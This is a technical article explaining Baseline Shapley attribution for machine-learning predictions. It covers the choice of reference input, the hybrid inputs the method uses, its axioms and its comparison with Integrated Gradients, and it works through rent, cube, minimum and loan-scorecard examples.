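# Baseline Shapley attribution: the choice of reference point and the hybrid inputs it creates

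## How Baseline Shapley attribution works

Baseline Shapley attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the difference between that prediction and the model's output for a reference input, called the baseline, and divides it among the input features. Each feature receives a score, called its attribution, and the scores add up to the whole difference. The method calculates these scores using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

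The method treats the model as a function f that takes the values of n features and returns one number. For a model that prices flats, the features might be floor area, location and year of construction, and the output a monthly rent. For a classifier, f can be the score of one class. The definition doesn't depend on how f works internally, so f can be a formula, a collection of decision trees or a neural network, as long as someone can run it on inputs they construct.

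The calculation compares a target input x, whose prediction somebody wants to understand (some papers call it the explicand), with a reference input x′, called the baseline. It divides the difference between their predictions, f(x) − f(x′), among the features. Asking why a predicted rent is 1600 is too vague without a baseline prediction, such as 500, to compare it with. The user chooses the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common choices, including an input of all zeros, the mean of the data, a case drawn from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred image.

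### Filling the gaps with baseline values

Shapley's rule assumes that any subset of the participants could have acted without the rest. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the rule determines each employee's share. In game theory, the employees are called players, any set of them is a coalition, and the value function assigns each coalition a number, in this case the profit.

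A prediction model does not come with a value function, because it does not run on half an input. A rent formula needs a location as well as an area. Somebody has to decide what "the prediction from area alone" is supposed to mean, and Baseline Shapley settles the matter by filling the gaps with the baseline's values. For a coalition S of features,

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest)

The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values from the target input and all the others take their values from the baseline. An input that mixes the two in this way is a hybrid input. Only two coalitions involve no mixing. The empty coalition gives the baseline, so v(∅) = f(x′), and the coalition of all features gives the target input, so its value is f(x).

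If a feature has the same value in the target input and in the baseline, its score is zero however heavily the model relies on it, because switching it from the baseline's value to the target's leaves every hybrid unchanged.

### The Shapley formula

Suppose someone starts from the baseline and switches the features to their target values one at a time, in some order, running the model after every switch. Each switch changes the output by some amount, and that amount is the feature's contribution in this ordering. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), since each step begins where the previous one ended. The trouble is that a different ordering usually gives different contributions, and nothing in the problem favours one ordering over another. The Shapley value is the average over all of them. With n features there are n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the score of feature i is

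φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of features that come before i in the ordering. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave the definition in just this form: put the players in random order, every order equally likely, and take the expected amount that a player's arrival adds.

Many orderings produce the same difference, because v depends on which features have already switched and not on the sequence in which they did so. Collecting the equal terms turns the average over orderings into a weighted sum over coalitions:

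φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the weight is the fraction of the n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In these orderings, the features in S fill the first |S| places, in any of |S|! sequences, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 features come after i, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Multiplying the two counts gives the number of such orderings, and dividing by n! gives the weight.

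The counting also explains why the weights are so uneven. In a random ordering, feature i is equally likely to be in any of the n places, so each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight of 1/n. That weight is divided equally among the coalitions of that size, and there are many more coalitions of middling size than of extreme size. With ten features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, and so does the coalition of the nine other features. There are 126 coalitions of four other features, so each has a weight of 1/1260. A fifth of the total weight therefore goes to two comparisons, one that changes only feature i in the baseline and one that changes only feature i in the target back to its baseline value. In the comparisons that make up the other four fifths, both inputs are hybrids.

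### A worked example

A model calculates a flat's rent by multiplying two features, its area and a rate per square metre that represents its location. The target flat has 80 m² at a rate of 20, so its rent is 1600. The baseline flat has 50 m² at a rate of 10, so its rent is 500. The difference to explain is 1100.

There are two hybrids. The target's area with the baseline's location gives 80 × 10 = 800, and the baseline's area with the target's location gives 50 × 20 = 1000. Two features allow two orderings:

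| Ordering | Contribution of area | Contribution of location | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area first, then location | 800 − 500 = 300 | 1600 − 800 = 800 | 1100 |
| Location first, then area | 1600 − 1000 = 600 | 1000 − 500 = 500 | 1100 |
| Average (the score) | 450 | 650 | 1100 |

Baseline Shapley therefore attributes 450 of the 1100 price difference to the target flat's size and 650 to its location. The weighted sum over coalitions gives the same result because both weights are 1/2 when there are two features.

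Each rent can be drawn as a rectangle with the area along one side and the rate along the other. The larger rectangle exceeds the smaller by three pieces. The first is 30 extra square metres at the old rate, worth 300, and is due to area. The second is the old 50 square metres at 10 more per square metre, worth 500, and is due to location. The third is the corner, 30 extra square metres at 10 more per square metre, worth another 300. Its attribution is ambiguous because it exists only when both features change. In each ordering, the whole corner is credited to the feature that changes last. Averaging the two orderings splits it equally, so area gets 300 + 150 and location gets 500 + 150.

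Scores can be negative, and they can be large even when the target's output is close to the baseline's. If the target flat were in a district where the rate is 5, its rent would be 400, only 100 below the baseline. The hybrids would then be 800 and 250, so area would score 225 and location −325, which sum to −100.

The weights begin to matter with three features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is the product of the amount bought, the price per unit and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5 from one quarter to the next, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the function's slope at the final values overstates the increase, because the slopes vary over changes this large. This method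 attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, a total of 130.5, although expenditure rose by only 86.

The Shapley formula scores each feature by a weighted sum of the effects of changing it. Raising the amount from 4 to 5 adds 1 if nothing else has changed yet, 12 if only the price has risen, 1.5 if only the exchange rate has, and 18 if both have. With three features, the weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the amount's score is about 8.6. The same calculation gives about 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, and the three scores add up to 86, the total change in the output.

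### How many runs, and the usual shortcut

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so n features form 2^n coalitions, and an exact calculation runs the model once for each. All but two of these runs are on hybrid inputs. The rent example needs four runs, two of them on hybrids. Ten features need 1,024 runs, and twenty need 1,048,576. Features with the same value in both inputs don't count, because switching them creates no new input. Chen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows.

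The usual solution is to sample orderings instead of going through all of them. Each pass starts from the baseline, switches the features to their target values in a random order, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is its average contribution over all passes. One pass needs only n − 1 new runs, because the outputs for the baseline and the target are already known and each run gives both the end of one step and the start of the next. The contributions in every pass sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too, even after a few passes. The estimates are right on average, but two people who draw different orderings will get somewhat different scores.

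One refinement is to follow each ordering with its reverse. This gives exact scores for the rent model, which has only those two orderings. It also gives exact scores for any number of features if they interact only two at a time, because each pair's joint effect goes to one feature in the first ordering and to the other in the reverse. Another refinement samples orderings separately for each feature and takes more samples for features whose contributions vary most. This method no longer reuses runs, and the scores don't sum exactly unless the user corrects them afterwards.

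Which variant converges fastest seems to depend on the number of features. Chen and colleagues (2022) measured each estimator's error against exact Baseline Shapley scores on tree models with 10, 79 and 280 features. For the two smaller models, the best was a paired version of KernelSHAP, which draws coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. For the 280-feature model, the variants that concentrate their draws on the more variable features did best, probably because many of the features hardly affect the output and need few draws.

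Exact scores were available for the comparison because tree models allow a faster calculation, whose time grows with the size of the trees rather than with 2^n. For a linear model, the score of a feature can be calculated directly by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between its target value and its baseline value. These shortcuts don't change the scores. A tree model's scores still depend on how the model behaves on hybrid inputs, even if the program never constructs those inputs.

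### Two other value functions

The Shapley formula works with any value function, and two others are widely used. Both replace the single baseline with a distribution D of cases, usually the training data.

The first is averaged-baseline Shapley, which also goes by the names random-baseline, marginal and interventional Shapley:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S; x′_rest) ], with x′ drawn from D

The absent features take their values from each baseline case in turn, and v(S) is the average output. Because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v, this gives the same result as averaging the Baseline Shapley scores for each baseline. Chen and colleagues caution that "interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not the things in the world that those inputs describe. This also applies to a single baseline. Replacing a rate of 10 with 20 in the rent formula shows what the formula does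 with 20, but not what else about a flat would change if its district became fashionable.

The second is conditional Shapley, or on-manifold Shapley:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], with X drawn from D

Here the average includes only cases that match the target input on the features in S, and it is much harder to estimate in practice.

The two methods treat relations between features differently. Suppose D is a register of all flats in a city, and S contains only area. The averaged-baseline version sets every flat's area to 80 m², keeps its rate unchanged and averages the resulting rents. The conditional version averages the rents of only the flats that really have 80 m². If large flats are mostly in cheap districts, the second average is lower. If area and location are independent, the 80 m² flats have the same spread of rates as the whole register, so the two averages are equal. The two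 methods generally give different scores when features are dependent, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the scores are identical when the features are independent under D.

For the empty coalition, both value functions equal the average prediction over D. The scores therefore add up to f(x) minus that average, so they explain why the output differs from the average prediction rather than from the prediction at a single baseline.

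### Where the method comes from

Shapley had economic games in mind. In one of his examples from 1967, a landlord owns a cornfield and a number of peasants own nothing but their labour. They arrive in random order. If the landlord arrives fifth, the four peasants already there can use his field to produce a crop, which they could not do before. His share is the average of the amounts his arrival adds, taken over all the places he could have in the order. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls that in 1962 he proposed reinterpreting Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions, so that a firm with decentralised decisions could use them to assign joint costs to its parts.

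Economists later extended the idea to participants who demand variable quantities. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) describes the Shapley–Shubik method, which applies the Shapley formula to stand-alone costs. A coalition's stand-alone cost is the cost of meeting its members' demands if everyone else demanded nothing. The method is already Baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero, because members of the coalition keep their demands and everyone else's demand is set to 0.

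In a cost-sharing problem, zero is the natural starting point, and a larger demand never lowers the cost. Sun and Sundararajan dropped both restrictions in 2011. They divided the change in a function between any two points and allowed negative shares, with uses such as pay-per-click advertising and portfolio analysis in mind. Their functions were known formulas, like the importing firm's expenditure, rather than models learned from data.

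Researchers who wanted to explain learned models had tried several ways of removing a feature, including the laborious method of retraining the model on every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified much of this work under SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They defined SHAP values by the conditional value function, then simplified it to make computation easier. By assuming that the features are independent, they replaced the conditional average with an average over all cases, which is the averaged-baseline version. By also assuming that the model is linear, they replaced the average of the outputs with the output for the average values, which is Baseline Shapley with the mean of the data as its baseline. Because the paper presented the second and third value functions as successive approximations of the first,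 a reader could easily mistake all three for a single method computed with different degrees of accuracy.

Sundararajan and Najmi objected to this in a paper first posted in 2019 and revised in 2020. They pointed out that researchers justified their scores by the theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain desirable properties, although the different value functions led to very different scores for the same prediction. They compared the three, named the single-baseline version Baseline Shapley, or BShap, and proved a uniqueness theorem for it, stated in terms of the model and the baseline.

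## The minimum and the cube: what the axioms fix and what they leave open

Sundararajan and Najmi could not simply reuse Shapley's theorem because it covers players who are either present or absent, while a feature such as floor area can take any value in a range. Shapley's four axioms still make sense for such features, but more than one method satisfies them, including Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to explain neural networks. It adds up the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the target input. Distinguishing the two methods requires further axioms.

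### Seven axioms

An axiom here is a property that an attribution method must have for every model, target input and baseline. Dummy, efficiency, linearity and symmetry come from Shapley, and the other three come from the cost-sharing literature. Some papers call efficiency "completeness".

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output scores zero. | A rent formula ignores the colour of the front door, so the colour scores 0. |
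| Efficiency | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). | Area's 450 and location's 650 make up the whole 1100 difference in rent. |
| Linearity | The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. | Area's score for rent plus heating is its score for rent plus its score for heating. |
| Symmetry | Two features that the model treats interchangeably score the same if their target values are equal and their baseline values are equal. | A model adds up the areas of two bedrooms. Both measure 12 m² in the target flat and 10 m² in the baseline flat, so they score the same. |
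| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point, and adapting the model to match, leaves the scores unchanged. | A temperature scores the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. |
| Demand monotonicity | If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its target value never lowers its score. | With a target flat of 90 m² instead of 80 m², area's score rises from 450 to 600. |
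| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is all zeros, the scores are proportional to the target values. | Two people order together and the bill depends on the total quantity. One orders five units and the other one, so they split the bill 5 to 1. |

The other axioms do not imply symmetry. Lundberg and Lee claimed that they do, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a rule that always switches the features in the same fixed order. For the product x1 × x2 × x3, with every feature rising from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until the last switch. The rule therefore gives x3, switched last, a score of 1 and the others 0, although the three features are interchangeable in the model. Baseline Shapley gives each of them 1/3.

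Sun and Sundararajan proved in 2011 that the axioms shared by Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients determine the scores for any function that is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. A multilinear function, like the rent formula, changes at a constant rate in each feature while the others stay fixed. An additive function is a sum of terms that each use a single feature. They also showed that more than one method satisfies their axioms outside this class.

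Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions for the rent formula. Along the straight line from the baseline flat to the target flat, the rate averages 15 and the area averages 65 m², so Integrated Gradients attributes 30 × 15 = 450 to area and 10 × 65 = 650 to location. Feng, Zhou and colleagues confirmed by direct calculation that the two methods agree on additive models and on products of different features, in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022). They can disagree only on functions with more complicated interactions.

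### The cube

Let f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)³, with the target input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 216. The two hybrids are (5, 0), with an output of 125, and (0, 1), with an output of 1.

| Ordering | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 125 − 0 = 125 | 216 − 125 = 91 | 216 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 216 − 1 = 215 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 216 |
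| Average (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 | 216 |

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's change by the average slope of the function along the straight line:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

At a fraction t of the way, the input is (5t, t). The slope is the same for both features, 3 × (6t)² = 108t², which averages 36 as t goes from 0 to 1. So x1 scores 5 × 36 = 180 and x2 scores 1 × 36 = 36.

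Integrated Gradients splits the 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, as proportionality requires. Baseline Shapley does not, because it averages x2's contribution over both orders. The single unit of x2 adds 1 to the output when it comes first and 91 when it comes after the five units of x1.

Whether proportionality is desirable depends on what the features are. If six identical units go into a total, it seems odd to charge more for one person's unit than for another's. The case is weaker for a model that combines age with blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, support the axiom but concede that at first glance it looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Combined with affine scale invariance, proportionality also applies to weighted sums. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies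 each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Rescaling the features turns the weighted sum into a plain one, so the two axioms together require each score to be proportional to the feature's weighted change from the baseline. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, but Baseline Shapley generally doesn't.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients also differ on products of powers. For x1 × x2² with a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives a third to x1 and two thirds to x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, multiplying the hundredth power of one feature by another feature. Baseline Shapley still splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of it, which they find fairer. The equal split also has a rationale, since setting either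 feature back to zero makes the output zero.

### The minimum

A workshop needs one frame and one motor for each machine it builds. With x1 frames and x2 motors, it can build min(x1, x2) machines. The target input is again (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so there is one machine to attribute.

Both hybrids give zero, because neither five frames without a motor nor one motor without a frame makes a machine. Whichever part is added last therefore gets the credit for the machine, and Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders to give frames and motors 0.5 each. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, along which there are 5t frames and t motors. Motors are scarcer throughout, so an extra frame never adds anything, and Integrated Gradients gives frames 0 and motors 1.

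This example also shows how Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. If the workshop had material for only 0.9 of a frame instead of five frames, frames would be the scarcer part and would score 0.9. Raising their number from 0.9 to 5 never lowers the output, yet it lowers their score from 0.9 to 0. Under Baseline Shapley, their score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. If both target values are exactly 1, the whole line runs along the kink where frames and motors are equally scarce. The gradient does not exist there, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

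In the preprint they revised in February 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi give Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 for frames and −1.5 for motors for the minimum at (5, 1). These numbers follow if an absent feature drops out of the minimum instead of taking its baseline value of 0. Frames alone would then be worth 5 and motors alone 1, so frames would score ½ × 5 + ½ × (1 − 1) = 2.5 and motors ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 5) = −1.5. But the paper defines an absent feature as one that takes its baseline value, which makes both scores 0.5.

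*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proves that Baseline Shapley never gives a negative score when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the target. The minimum never falls when either feature rises, so this result also rules out −1.5. The error affects the illustration but not the theorems. It is easy to make because "leaving a feature out" sounds like the same thing as setting it to the baseline.

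### Corners of a box and points on its diagonal

The baseline and the target are opposite corners of a box with one dimension for each feature. Baseline Shapley runs the model only at corners, and every corner other than these two is a hybrid. Integrated Gradients uses only points on the diagonal between the baseline and the target. For the cube, it uses inputs such as (2.5, 0.5) instead of the hybrids (5, 0) and (0, 1).

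Points on the diagonal can be unrealistic too. A flat of 65 m² at a rate of 15, halfway between the two flats, could well exist, but no applicant is halfway between having a diploma and not having one. For a photograph with a black baseline, the diagonal consists of darker versions of the picture, which Sundararajan and Najmi expect to look more natural than one with some pixels blacked out. Integrated Gradients also needs a model with usable gradients. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the method doesn't apply to it. For this reason, Feng and colleagues recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data, where trees are common.

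Feng and colleagues also measured how far the methods differ on fitted neural networks. In one of their 2022 simulations, the true function was additive, so both methods should have given the same scores. In another, it contained products, a maximum and an absolute value. For each function, they generated 10,000 cases, trained networks on them and explained 100 randomly drawn inputs against a baseline in the middle of the data. The methods disagreed somewhat even on networks trained on the additive function, but Feng and colleagues judged the differences to be modest. The features were independent and uniformly distributed, so every hybrid fell within the region where the networks had training data. This favoured Baseline Shapley, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when hybrids fall outside that region.

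Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both follow paths from the baseline to the target. Baseline Shapley averages over all paths along the edges of the box that change one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients takes the diagonal. According to a 2022 theorem that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate, any method for smooth functions that satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy, and gives no negative scores when the function never decreases, must be an average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. These axioms do not determine which paths to use.

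Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, which Schut and colleagues published in July 2026, uses that freedom to connect the two methods. It puts the features in a random order, divides them into groups of a chosen size, and moves one group at a time from baseline to target. The features in a group move together in a straight line, and Integrated Gradients divides the resulting change in output among them. The final scores are averages over all orderings. The method is equivalent to Baseline Shapley when each group has one feature and to Integrated Gradients when a single group contains all the features.

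A cube with three features shows a case in between. Let f = (x1 + x2 + x3)³, with the target (3, 2, 1) and a baseline of zeros. If x1 and x2 move first, the output rises to 125, which they share 3 to 2, as 75 and 50. Then x3 moves alone and gets the remaining 91. Working through the other two possible pairs and averaging gives the middle column:

| Feature | Groups of 1 (Baseline Shapley) | Groups of 2 | One group of 3 (Integrated Gradients) |
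|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 3 | 102 | 104 | 108 |
| x2 = 2 | 74 | 73.3 | 72 |
| x3 = 1 | 40 | 38.7 | 36 |
| Sum | 216 | 216 | 216 |

Schut and colleagues wanted a practical way to approximate Baseline Shapley on images. Even a 28 × 28 image has about 3.2 × 10^1930 pixel orderings, and sampling them one pixel at a time is slow. Their sampled version uses large groups of pixels. They report that, on image classifiers, its scores closely resemble sampled Baseline Shapley scores and take orders of magnitude less time to compute. This is an empirical result about those networks, and the cube shows that group size can change the exact scores.

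### The uniqueness theorems and their route through cost sharing

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the dummy, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity axioms, given two technical conditions. One is that a feature's score approaches zero as its target value approaches its baseline value. The other is that a feature doesn't get a negative score for increasing if increasing it never lowers the output. The theorem also needs efficiency, which they treat as part of the problem's framing, because doubling every Baseline Shapley score would still satisfy the other axioms.

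The companion theorem for Integrated Gradients uses proportionality instead of demand monotonicity. No method can satisfy both properties along with the other conditions, because adding demand monotonicity to those conditions leaves only Baseline Shapley, which fails proportionality on the cube.

Both proofs use a result about cost-sharing problems, in which the baseline is zero, demands are non-negative and costs never fall as demands rise. A prediction model rarely meets these conditions, so Sundararajan and Najmi show how to turn any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. One example is the flat in the cheap district from the previous section, with 80 m² at a rate of 5 against a baseline of 50 m² at a rate of 10.

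1. Affine scale invariance allows a change of units. Measure area as u, the square metres above 50, and location as z, the amount by which the rate falls short of 10. The baseline becomes (0, 0) and the target (30, 5). The rent is now (50 + u) × (10 − z).
2. The rent still falls as z rises, by at most 80 per unit. Adding 80u + 80z gives a function that never falls in either feature. The rent is this new function minus 80u + 80z, and both of these are valid cost-sharing problems.
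3. By linearity, the scores for the rent are the scores for the new function minus the scores for 80u + 80z. Area gets 2625 − 2400 = 225, and location gets 75 − 400 = −325, the same as by direct calculation.

The theorem from cost sharing allows only one set of scores for each of the two problems, and so only one for their difference. The second step works only if there is a limit to how steeply the function can fall, so the proof assumes that the model has continuous and bounded slopes.

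### Whether the theorems hold for neural networks

Many neural networks break that assumption because they are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so their slope jumps at zero. One ReLU is enough to calculate the minimum, since min(x1, x2) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). Decision trees are even further from what the theorem covers, because their outputs themselves jump.

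In 2022, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn raised a broader objection to the uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients, both the 2017 original and the one by Sundararajan and Najmi. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn summarise it, models differ so much from cost functions that theorems about one do not carry over directly to the other. The proof for Baseline Shapley also relies on cost sharing, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

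Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since given new uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients. The proofs cover networks with smooth layers, ReLUs and maximum functions, but only the cases where Integrated Gradients is defined. In those cases, it is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, affine scale invariance and proportionality and gives no negative scores when the output never decreases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive it from other sets of requirements, such as using a single path and satisfying symmetry and affine scale invariance.

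These theorems do not extend to Baseline Shapley. Schut and colleagues prove that it satisfies eight axioms on the same kind of network, including dummy, efficiency, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, also satisfy all eight, so these axioms do not single it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and point out that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property.

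### No axiom chooses the baseline

Even a flawless uniqueness theorem would only determine how to divide f(x) − f(x′) once x′ has been chosen. If the baseline for the workshop with five frames and one motor is a workshop with five of each, output falls from 5 machines to 1. Frames score 0 because their number is the same in both workshops, and motors score −4. With the empty workshop as the baseline, frames and motors scored 0.5 each. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom in the theorem for Baseline Shapley, even though the score for motors changes from positive to negative.

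Affine scale invariance is the only axiom that relates one baseline to another, and it applies when the model and the target change units along with the baseline. It doesn't help choose which of two real workshops makes the better comparison. Sarpong and Commey therefore list the reference point and the path as separate choices and argue that studies should report both.

Averaging over many baselines replaces the choice of one input with the choice of a distribution, and it can violate the symmetry axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. Suppose the first equals 2 in 90% of the baselines and the second in 50%. For a target where both equal 2, the first feature scores 0.1 and the second 0.5, even though swapping them never changes the output. The scores depend on how unusual each value is as well as on the model. Conditional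 Shapley, which averages over matching cases, can even violate the dummy axiom when features are dependent.

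## A refused loan explained against three reference applicants

A lender that refuses someone credit often has to name its main reasons, and the reasons can change with the applicant it uses as a baseline. Many lenders rate applications with a scorecard, a formula that gives points for each item and adds them up. Here is an invented one:

score = 600 + 20 × income − 2 × debt + 4 × history

Income is in thousands of dollars a month, debt in thousands of dollars, and history is how many years the applicant has had credit. The lender approves applications that score at least 640. An applicant with an income of 3, a debt of 50 and a history of 2 scores 600 + 60 − 100 + 8 = 568, so the lender refuses the loan.

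### The linear formula and the zero score

A scorecard of this kind is a linear model:

f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_nx_n

Each b is a fixed weight, such as the 20 points for every thousand dollars of income. Switching feature i from its baseline value to its target value changes only one term of the sum, from b_i x′_i to b_i x_i. The other terms are the same before and after the switch, so they cancel in the difference. For every coalition S without i,

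v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = b_i(x_i − x′_i)

The Shapley formula takes a weighted average of these differences. They are all equal, so the average is the same number:

φ_i = b_i(x_i − x′_i)

Neither the order of the switches nor the use of hybrids affects the attributions here. A hybrid may combine values that no real applicant has, but switching one feature leaves the points for the others unchanged, so they cancel when the two scores are subtracted. This is true of any additive model. If the points for income follow a curve g instead of a straight line, the attribution to income is g(x_i) − g(x′_i).

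When x_i = x′_i, switching the feature changes nothing, so the formula gives zero, as Baseline Shapley does for any model. A zero score therefore doesn't mean that the scorecard ignores the feature.

### Three baselines for one refusal

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 40 and a history of 10, and therefore scores 660. The refused applicant scores 92 points lower. Income accounts for 20 × (3 − 5) = −40 of these points, debt for −2 × (50 − 40) = −20, and history for 4 × (2 − 10) = −32.

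The lender could also use people who scored 640 or slightly more. Suppose these just-approved applicants have an average income of 4, debt of 25 and credit history of 4 years. Those who, like the refused applicant, have had credit for only two years have an average income of 5.5 and debt of 35.

| Baseline (income, debt, history) | Its score | Difference to explain | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
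| Average applicant (5, 40, 10) | 660 | −92 | −40 | −20 | −32 |
| Average just-approved applicant (4, 25, 4) | 646 | −78 | −20 | −50 | −8 |
| Average just-approved applicant with two years of history (5.5, 35, 2) | 648 | −80 | −50 | −30 | 0 |

The application and the scorecard are the same in every row, but the leading reason changes from income to debt and back to income. A lender that names two reasons will name income and history if the baseline is the average applicant, but debt and income if it is the average just-approved applicant.

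The scores in the first row explain why this application is weaker than the average one. They may not explain the refusal, because a strict lender might also refuse its average applicant. The second row explains why this person failed when others narrowly passed. The third row explains what separates this person from people who passed with an equally short history.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2020) treats explanations as contrastive: they explain why one thing happened rather than another, and the choice of reference inputs specifies the alternative. The paper recommends choosing references to suit the question and looking at the scores for individual references as well as the average, which can hide differences between them. For example, one of the just-approved applicants might have the same income and history as the refused applicant but a debt of only 10. This person scores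 648, and the refused applicant scores 80 points lower entirely because of debt.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini et al., 2022) uses counterfactuals as references, meaning inputs similar to the target for which the model reaches the opposite decision. The contrast need not involve a decision threshold. Chen and colleagues, for example, compare an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men, which leaves out most of what age and sex contribute.

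### The comparisons described in US credit rules

The first two baselines correspond to methods that US credit rules describe. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to obtain them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss the regulator's official interpretation of this duty in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Under that interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons.

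The interpretation gives two methods as examples. One selects the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average for all applicants instead.

On the invented scorecard, the applicant gets 60 points for income and the average applicant gets 100, a shortfall of 40. This difference is the Baseline Shapley score, because b_i x_i − b_i x′_i = b_i(x_i − x′_i). The two methods therefore reproduce the table's second and first rows, and give this applicant different leading reasons. (On a scorecard with curved or stepped points, average points correspond to an average over many baselines rather than to one average applicant.) The applicant would not see how close the choice was, because a notice can name the factors without giving amounts.

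These duties were still in force in 2026, although some of the related guidance had been withdrawn. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, clarified in 2022 that lenders owe accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, along with other guidance. A final rule of April 2026 removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Sudjianto and Burakov, who consulted the interpretation in September 2026, describe the same two comparisons in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They add that the texts they cite do not specifically address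 Shapley scores for groups of features.

### Matching what the applicant cannot change

Sundararajan and Najmi use a loan refusal to argue that the baseline should take into account what the applicant can change. An applicant can pay off debt, for example, but cannot acquire ten years of credit history by next month. A refused applicant can do more with an explanation based on something they can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma, than with one based on their age. If the baseline matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, those features score zero and the whole difference in model output is attributed to the others.

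The simplest way to construct a matched baseline is to take the average just-approved applicant and replace the history of 4 with the refused applicant's 2. On a linear scorecard, this leaves the other attributions at −20 for income and −50 for debt. But the new baseline, (4, 25, 2), scores 638, so the lender would refuse it too, and the attributions would then explain the difference between two refusals.

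The baseline in the table's third row avoids this because it is an average of people who passed with two years of history. In this example, those people made up for their short history with higher incomes. Matching on history therefore also changed the baseline's income and debt, and income replaced debt as the leading reason for the refusal. A lender that wants the matched baseline to pass has to decide which features should compensate for the short history.

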